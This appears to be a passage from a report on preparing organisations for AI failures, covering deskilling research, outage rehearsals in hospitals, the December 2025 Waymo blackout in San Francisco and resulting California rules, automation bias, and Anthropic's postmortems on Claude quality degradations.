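Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the Norwegian and Polish results side by side, but their levels are not directly comparable because the Norwegian team counted examinations that found any polyp of at least 5 mm.

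| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

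That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term abilities, but less so for anyone planning for an outage, which affects people who were using the AI the day before. The Polish arrangement is closer to an outage. The experienced Norwegians also showed no measurable gain from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The study included six of them and could have missed a real decline, since its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

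A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in examinations without AI either. Its doctors worked in rooms with and without AI throughout, just as the Polish doctors worked on days with and without it, so this aspect of study design cannot explain every conflicting result. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team wrote that studies of skill loss differ too much in length, patients and method to allow a firm conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

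### Which skills fade

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. But control skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that recent practice predicted their precision better than total experience did.

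If the same is true of other work, an organisation should worry about the planning around a task at least as much as the task itself. After a year with the AI, a radiologist may still recognise a bleed but lose track of which of 40 patients should come next. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which accountants had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

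For most work involving AI, no one knows how often people need to practise. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates that skills fade about 25 times faster in some fields than in others, with flying skills among the slowest to fade. But it fits each rate to a single measured decline and attributes the Polish result entirely to skill loss, so its estimates are too rough for setting a practice timetable.

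### People who never learn the skill

A junior employee who has always worked with AI has never developed the skills to work without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling may be the worse long-term problem when staff are expected to take over manually, because a refresher course cannot restore skills they never had.

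Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks using a software library they had not used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work.

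People's scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole job finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. This comparison is only suggestive because the 26 people in the AI group were split across six patterns of use, which they chose themselves.

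Losing the AI without warning can also make people give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it for the last three. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion more easily if they had the AI. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and there was no significant difference in skipping. Participants earned the same whether they answered or not, so the results are weak evidence of how hard someone such as a nurse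 would try at work.

AI can also teach, as *The Economics of Generative AI* argues, citing the call-centre outages mentioned earlier. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching while AI showed them an expert's movements. They did better than a control group, even when tested without the guidance. In both cases AI showed people how a skilled person works, and they still did the work themselves.

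### Keeping skills in use

One simple precaution is to have people think before they consult the AI. *Borrowed or kept?* reports a writing experiment in which some participants had to adopt the AI's output and others had to settle on their own position first. Twenty minutes later, working without AI, the first group reasoned worse than people who had never used it, but the second group did not. A radiologist could note a first impression before seeing the AI's flags. This takes time, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit lasts for months. Mori told Lenharo that there is currently "no established solution against deskilling".

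The more direct method is regular manual work, as Bainbridge recommended. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled practice with the AI off, either in routine work or in a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure separately how well staff perform with and without AI.

When doctors practise without AI on real patients, those patients lose any benefit the AI would have given them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI tool and fell by 0.7 percentage points at the others, which suggests a benefit of about 4.9 points. If doctors worked without AI on one day in 20, overall detection would fall by about a quarter of a point, or one patient in 400. That loss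 may be acceptable if it keeps a whole department able to work through an outage, though practising on a simulator would avoid it.

No organisation can maintain every old skill, and some skills aren't worth the effort. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, surgeons learned to deal with many of those complications without opening it. An organisation can let a skill lapse once there is another reliable way to handle the same emergency. Until then, it is sensible to maintain the skills that the organisation's fallback plan assumes people have.

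Setting a minimum amount of recent practice helps people keep those skills. US rules, for example, require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A hospital could require each radiologist to have sorted a certain number of scans by hand in the past quarter, though it would have to choose the number by testing radiologists.

### Practising surprise

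Practice may prepare people only for the versions of an emergency they have rehearsed. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure in a simulator. When an emergency was presented as it had been in training, the pilots responded well and similarly to one another. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

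Less predictable training seems to help people handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues had two groups, 20 pilots in total, practise handling control problems in a simulator. The group that practised in varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise test afterwards. The trial was small and the test came soon after the training, but varying the time, place and type of failure takes little effort, so it is worth doing anyway.

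Training can also let people see the AI make mistakes, so that they learn to check it. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends teaching clinicians about an AI's typical errors to reduce automation bias. Experiencing errors may work better than being warned about them, but the evidence is mixed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the program's advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not thoroughly enough.

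In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Juergen Sauer and colleagues trained 45 people on a similar simulation. For some the program worked perfectly, for some it gave wrong diagnoses, and for some it missed faults altogether. In a test a week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with a program that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had learned to be wary when the program reported nothing and to trust it when it reported a fault. Differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test. Training should therefore include every kind of error that matters, and staff will probably need it more than once.

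### A rehearsal from start to finish

The hospital with the head-scan tool could run a rehearsal as follows.

1. *Choose a failure.* The planners pick one event that would threaten an essential service, and describe it exactly. Here the AI stops flagging urgent scans at 10 a.m. but shows no error message.
2. *Limit the harm.* They choose a quiet morning and keep the real AI running for a radiologist outside the exercise, who passes on any urgent scan at once. One person has the authority to end the rehearsal, and everyone knows the phrase that stops it. A real emergency or a growing queue ends it automatically.
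3. *Withdraw or corrupt the AI.* Withdrawing it means hiding the flags. Corrupting it means showing wrong ones, which is a harder test because the screen looks normal. The planners should do this only with old scans whose correct answers they know, clearly marked in the software so that no result enters a patient's record.
4. *Observe.* Someone with a clock writes down when a member of staff first suspects a fault, whom they call, what they can't find and when manual sorting begins. The observer does not help, except to prevent harm.
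5. *Debrief.* The group meets the same day, while people still remember what they were thinking. If a radiographer waited ten minutes before speaking up, the useful question is what made waiting seem reasonable. The meeting ends with a short list of repairs, each with an owner and a date. Meanwhile, an engineer removes the test scans and confirms that the AI's flags are back.
6. *Repeat.* A few weeks later the hospital tries again with different people at a different hour, to find out whether the repairs work. It then changes the failure.

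The organisers of a rehearsal should tell managers and the AI's provider in advance, or the provider's engineers may start investigating a fault that doesn't exist. They can tell staff the month but not the day. Complete secrecy is riskier, because frightened staff may take drastic steps, and people who feel tricked are less likely to be honest in the debrief.

### Choosing the kind of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a live system, or of a close copy, as in the rehearsal above. The ratings in the table are judgements, and costs vary by organisation.

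| Exercise | Realism | Cost | Risk | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Low | A few hours of staff time | Almost none | Unclear authority, missing phone numbers, gaps in the plan |
| Simulator | High for the task, if it resembles the real workplace | High to build, moderate to run | Low | Manual skill, rare or dangerous failures |
| Fault injection | Very high | Engineers' and observers' time | Real harm if the safeguards fail | Noticing a fault, automatic switching, deciding under pressure |
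| Scheduled day without AI | High for manual work, but no surprise | Slower work or extra staff | Loss of the AI's benefit that day | Manual skill, true capacity |

It makes sense to start with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through what they would do in a failure. If nobody in the discussion knows who can declare downtime, the hospital can fix that without touching the AI. But people describing what they would do tend to assume that the phone gets answered and the password works, so the exercise cannot establish how long anything takes.

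More realistic exercises reveal behaviour that people would not predict in a meeting. Kripa Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes some of the company-wide disaster tests that Google has run for years. In one, staff needed to make a large emergency purchase of fuel for a data centre running on generators. Google had a documented process for emergency spending, but the staff instead found someone willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

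A day without AI tests capacity better than the other exercises, because staff have to get through a full day's real work. But it doesn't test whether they would notice a failure, since everyone knows the AI is off. The hospital therefore needs at least two kinds of exercise. For a tool whose failure could kill someone within minutes, it should use a simulator before testing anything on a live system.

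### Judging readiness

Many organisations record training attendance because it is easy to count, but neither attendance nor good everyday results show that people are ready for disruption. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. An editorial on the veterans' study raised the same worry about trainees, whose weaknesses AI might hide until it is removed.

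Five measures are more informative: the time to notice the failure, the time to decide on the fallback, the time to restore the service by any means, the quality of manual work, and the share of staff who have practised it recently. Suppose the hospital has set an impact tolerance of 30 minutes without sorted scans. It also requires manual sorting to pick out at least 95% of urgent scans. All 12 members of the team attend the rehearsal, with these results:

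| Measure | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 |
| Time to notice | 14 minutes | |
| Time to decide | 9 minutes | |
| Time to restore sorting by hand | 18 minutes | |
| Total interruption | 41 minutes | 30 minutes or less |
| Urgent test scans found by hand | 18 of 20 (90%) | 95% or more |
| Staff who sorted scans themselves | 4 of 12 (33%) | 12 of 12 within a year |

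Attendance was perfect, but the service interruption ran 11 minutes over the limit. The hospital could easily have missed this by starting the clock when a manager declared downtime, which would have given a time of 18 minutes, comfortably within the limit. The clock has to start when the flags stop, because patients are at risk from that moment.

The observer's notes show that the radiographer who noticed the fault spent nine minutes reaching a manager, and that staff spent ten of the last 18 minutes looking for a password. If radiographers could declare downtime themselves, the decision might take two minutes, which would bring the total to 34. Keeping the password in a sealed envelope at the desk would, on its own, bring the total to 31. Neither change is enough alone, but together they would cut the total to 24 minutes. Training staff to read scans faster would not have shortened either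 delay.

The hospital cannot tell whether its staff meet the 95% standard, because finding 18 of 20 test scans is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. Even a perfect score would not be enough, since a team that finds only 90% of urgent scans would get 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, the hospital would need 59 correct answers in a row. It can collect that many by combining results from several rehearsals, or by giving staff old scans to sort in quiet hours.

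The eight people who only watched should do the sorting in the next two rehearsals, four in each. At least one rehearsal should be at night, when fewer colleagues are around to notice that the flags have stopped.

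## Involving the people outside the organisation

A hospital can rehearse an AI failure with its own staff, but the ambulance crews who bring its patients and the clinics waiting for its scan results belong to other organisations. Many disruptions affect people like these, who have no control over the AI but often know something its operators need. Front-line staff may be in the same position if managers chose the tool without consulting them.

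| Who | What they know that the operator may not | What they need during a disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Where the next crew has to get through, and how urgently | Somebody who can move or stop the system |
| Local authorities | Road closures, evacuation routes, what else has failed | The location and state of the system |
| Customers and passengers | What is happening around them, and what a delay will cost them | A person to talk to, and another way to get the service |
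| Patients | Their symptoms and history, and whether a result fits them | To know that the AI is down and who is checking instead |
| Front-line workers | How the work gets done, including unofficial uses of the AI | Permission to stop it, and an answer when they report a fault |

People outside the organisation who know about a problem also need a way to act on it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger who sat in a stationary Waymo in San Francisco while two vandals smashed the windscreen. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

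### The blackout from the city's side

On 20 December 2025, while cars waited for Waymo's remote assistants, San Francisco's emergency staff were also unusually busy. The city's 911 dispatchers received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the large majority did not involve robotaxis. The fire department's calls rose by 58%. These figures come from an account that SFMTA, the city's transport agency, gave the state in February 2026, also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments.

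Waymo has a hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The delays affected emergency response. In one case, dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask for the car's removal, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

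At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

A quicker answer might have helped at Grant Avenue, but it would have done less for the ambulance, because the city had apparently got its request through at 5:28 and the car was still there 27 minutes later. The ambulance crew needed somebody near the car who could move it.

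Answering the phone should have been the easier problem. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes. If each takes three minutes to handle, one person would be busy less than a third of the time. By the Erlang C formula, about three callers in ten would have to wait with one person answering, and about one in 25 with two. The work would have needed somewhat more staff than this suggests, since calls bunch together and crews on the street may also have been ringing, but still very few compared with the number needed to advise hundreds of cars.

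According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline and the service handling the cars' requests therefore probably shared staff or some other resource. If so, this was a common-cause failure, and the hotline was slowest in the kind of event for which the city needed it.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. Seven involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, so the suspension did not end the city's work. The agency acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. It also believes the count is far too low, because staff prioritised running the service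 over filling in reports.

Waymo had already had a warning. On 8 June 2025, when San Francisco had activated its emergency operations centre for another event, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, which no company can rely on as an emergency procedure. Although dispatchers made only five calls that afternoon, the calls lasted longer on average than those in December. Any changes Waymo made in the following six months were not enough to prevent a repeat.

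### What the city wanted and what Waymo disclosed

In its February filing, San Francisco asked regulators to place four main duties on robotaxi companies:

- write emergency plans that suit the size of the fleet, and update them as the fleet or its territory grows;
- consult the affected public agencies while the plans are still drafts;
- test the plans with those agencies, in discussion and, where requested, on the road;
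- tell local authorities that ask how many cars stopped, where and for how long.

The city wanted to make these duties compulsory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit. That incentive has since weakened. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, let Waymo expand across 18 counties in August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

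The last request led to a dispute. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that he declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. CPUC's *Email Ruling* (2026) then set 30 January as the deadline for written comments. In its comments, Waymo volunteered the total of 1,593 stops, the number of cars in the area and the share of stops that ended without a retrieval. It had told Axios that it was still gathering information, so it may have needed the three weeks to count the stops.

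Waymo still claims that the details are confidential. Companies must already send the CPUC trip-level reports that include stoppages, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, so the state has information that the city's emergency planners lack. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised, and its incident response manager Sam Cooper took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", Wang reported. The company said it had increased training for hotline staff. But it would not say when it would add capacity or how many remote staff it had for its fleet, although it had published worldwide figures for both staff and cars two weeks earlier.

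Waymo has reasons for some secrecy. Competitors could use a complete list of stops to learn where its cars spend their time, and Waymo argues that interpreting the stops requires expert manual review. Many of the stops were probably brief and harmless. However, the cars stopped on public streets, and the city's own records cannot replace the company's because they contain only one incident for every 38 stops. An analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes an earlier warning that reports probably cover only a fraction of unplanned stops, partly because few people are out late at night to notice them.

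San Francisco wants the basic facts made public, but it also proposed that its staff and the companies review them together. A confidential review would meet the most urgent need, which is to learn whether cars tend to stop near fire stations or on ambulance routes, but it would not let residents judge the companies for themselves.

### What California now requires

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave emergency officials the power to order driverless cars out of an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Another law, SB 1246, takes effect in 2028. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each duty might have changed what happened on the evening of the blackout.

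| Duty on the company | From | Likely effect on 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds | 2026 | Ends the long holds, but does not move a car |
| Direct cars out of an area within two minutes of an official order | 2026 | Keeps some cars away from fires, but cannot free one that is stuck |
| Give first responders access to manual controls, and update the plan for working with them every year | 2026 | Small, since crews moved several cars anyway |
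| Tell cities where cars are and what state they are in during a system-wide failure | 2028 | Lets dispatchers send ambulances round blocked streets |
| Provide an on-site contact who can help with obstructions | 2028 | Could have freed the ambulance sooner, if the contact was close by |

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the two-minute rule requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet", so a company could meet the deadline while its cars sat in a traffic jam inside the zone. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which cars must clear the area within two minutes.

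The rules on physical help also have a gap until 2028. Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not oblige companies to assist at the scene. SB 1246 fills that gap. It also lets local authorities penalise a company whose car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The maximum penalty is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance case would probably have qualified, but a car that held up a fire engine for 20 minutes would not, even though that is a long delay in a fire.

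Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have given first responders an on-site contact within ten minutes, according to *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the time limit ignored geography and traffic, and that requiring at least one remote worker for every three cars took no account of how often cars need help. Both objections have some force. For example, a ten-minute limit that is easy to meet downtown may be impossible on a rural road. A later version, summarised by CalMatters, instead required the DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028. The law's effect will depend heavily on those guidelines.

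The DMV's summary does not mention joint exercises or consulting cities on emergency plans. The CPUC did not settle the matter this year either. The topics listed in its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), such as airport access and permit reinstatement, include neither emergency plans nor the disclosure of stoppages. The commissioners adopted the decision unanimously on 3 December, according to IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026). The wider proceeding remains open, so San Francisco may still get an answer.

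Regulators have stronger powers than fines. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from state freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The threat of such a restriction probably matters more to a company of Waymo's size than a $10,000 fine.

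### What a count of trained responders leaves out

Waymo says it had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025. The figure shows that the company made an effort to reach them, but, like the hospital's perfect attendance record, it is weak evidence that the people trained were prepared.

It is unclear from the total how many of the 25,000 worked in San Francisco, how many were on shift that Saturday or how long ago they had trained. More importantly, the delays came largely from Waymo's side, where training firefighters makes no difference. Dispatchers knew which number to call, and first responders moved stranded cars on at least four occasions by SFMTA's count.

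More training could even add to the city's burden. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. Training firefighters to move robotaxis helps when one blocks a fire engine, but it may also make the company less willing to pay for its own roadside crews. Better measures would be how long callers wait for a person to answer the hotline and how long the road stays blocked. Waymo could report both for every emergency call without revealing much about its business.

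### Research on involving workers and users

Involving people earlier, while an organisation is designing or adapting its AI, can help it find problems its managers would miss. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that a company needs to keep the whole organisation "in the loop", as well as the person using the AI. The chapter uses two case studies to describe ten ways of organising work around AI that predicts when machines will need maintenance. For example, specialists may interpret the AI's output together, then change their workflow and refine the rules for improving the system.

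Herrmann also points out that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. San Francisco's hotline is an example, because dispatchers had a number to call but could not rely on getting an answer. The chapter compares the effort and benefits of different arrangements, but it does not examine which recovers fastest from a failure.

Other studies have measured results, but not during disruptions. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of a surplus food charity to build an algorithm for deciding who should receive each donation. Involving them improved both the perceived fairness of the process and the distribution itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm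 if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This willingness is useful when an AI is working normally, but could be a disadvantage if it starts giving bad advice.

None of this work measured resilience, but a hospital could run a small test. It could let the staff of one department write their own downtime procedure, give another department a procedure written by managers, and compare the two in the same rehearsal. Results from only two departments would be suggestive at best, but several hospitals could combine their results.

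There are still good reasons to expect some benefit from involving outsiders. People who helped write a procedure are more likely to know where it is, and a dispatcher would have told Waymo very early that a hotline with a long queue is useless. But good contact cannot make up for every weakness. Waymo said it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre during the fireworks of 4 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Dozens of its cars still became stranded, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Barmann reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie afterwards asked the state to make companies prove, before they deploy, that they can keep traffic moving.

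### The cost of consultation, and when it is only for show

Consultation takes time that public agencies may not have. Suppose five robotaxi companies operate in a city. Each year, reviewing one company's plan takes city staff 40 hours, and a four-hour exercise with 20 staff takes another 80. Doing both separately for every company takes 600 hours a year, or about a third of a full-time job. Holding one exercise for all five companies would reduce the total to 280 hours. A joint exercise would also be more realistic, since a blackout affects every company's cars at once. Similarly, a company that operates in 18 counties would save effort by writing one common plan with a short local section for each county.

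Consultation also attracts people with an interest in the outcome. At the January conference, a union representing gig workers called for permit suspensions after dangerous incidents, and one rideshare driver told Axios that California should limit driverless cars to 5% of the rideshare fleet. Both have reason to want fewer robotaxis, but they may still be right about what happened. Another driver described being stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo, a kind of detail a company should want to hear. Organisers can take such an account seriously without accepting the speaker's proposal.

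The greater risk in consulting people outside the organisation is that nothing changes as a result. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues found that most AI projects with public or user participation consulted people without giving them much power over decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", or using people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. If nobody can name a part of the plan that changed because of the consultation, the meetings were probably a formality. It is also a bad sign if the people consulted don't see the plan until the organisation has approved it.

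### A usable minimum

A small organisation cannot consult everyone, but it can make four arrangements with the outsiders who would suffer most from a failure.

1. *A staffed contact line.* The people who answer should have no other job during a disruption, and should be able to see the system and get it moved or stopped. A test call at night, without warning, will show whether they can.
2. *Shared status information.* Outsiders need to know what has failed, where, since when and when to expect the next update. For a robotaxi fleet this could be a live map. For a scan reader it could be a message telling clinics which results to check again. It should not depend on the system that has failed.
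3. *An agreed way to move or disable the system.* In August 2025 a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. The agreement should say who may act without calling first, and how the company prevents strangers from doing the same. It also has to cover what happens next, because a disabled car still blocks the road.
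4. *A joint review.* Both sides bring their records of the event, agree on the times and give each repair an owner and a date.

Customers also need a contact line, which takes far more staff. When someone asks for a person, California's AB 1609 requires a large business to try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or else book an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). At the support desk described earlier, which receives 1,000 cases an hour and has staff for 250, the wait would pass 15 minutes five minutes after the AI failed. The desk would have to offer appointments almost immediately, so it should have a message offering them ready.

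The joint review is the easiest of the four to postpone, because by then the roads are clear and everyone has other work. In a joint review after 8 June 2025, Waymo and San Francisco would have had five phone calls to go through.

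## Noticing that the AI has got worse

Silent degradation is harder to see than a robotaxi stopped in the road in San Francisco, because the AI keeps answering and each answer looks much like the ones before it. Somebody has to notice that more of the answers are wrong than last month.

### Why a decline is harder to spot than an outage

An AI's answers to the same question vary even when nothing has changed. A health system in San Diego uses an LLM to help report on its care of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and asks the model each question several times. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% on whether a patient had severe sepsis. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has got worse, since it might have given the same answer before.

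Tests before a release cover only some of the ways people use a model, and their scores vary by chance. A model that normally gets 80% right will typically score nearly two percentage points higher or lower on a fresh set of 500 questions. An engineer who sees a drop of three points can easily put it down to luck.

The users could make up for these gaps if they checked every answer, but people check less when a system usually works.

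### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias makes people unreliable at catching an AI's mistakes, though just how unreliable varies between experiments. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions given to some of the doctors, who did significantly worse than the others even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

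Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the errors larger. The 7% probably understates the risk from a failing AI, because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments.

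People can also be too suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online participants with nothing at stake. But expertise offers limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten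 suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An organisation can address this by making corrections quick.

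These experiments measure whether people catch individual errors, not how long they take to realise that a familiar tool has changed, which matters more here. The chess experiment described earlier comes closer, but the quality of the advice dropped suddenly, and few real faults are as obvious.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

Providers have trouble noticing a decline as well. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how Claude gave some users worse answers for about a month. On 5 August 2025, a routing fault began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to balance the load between servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

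Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this second bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Bainbridge had warned four decades earlier about faults being hidden in this way in industrial plants.

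Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. The reports also contradicted each other. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many misrouted, while others saw nothing wrong.

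The company's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Engineers released the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it everywhere on 18 September.

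Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. The last promise is sensible because the privacy controls keep people's conversations from being read. A feedback button that sends one conversation with the user's consent gives engineers much of what they need.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

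Seven months later, Anthropic published a second review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

| What Anthropic changed | Start | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
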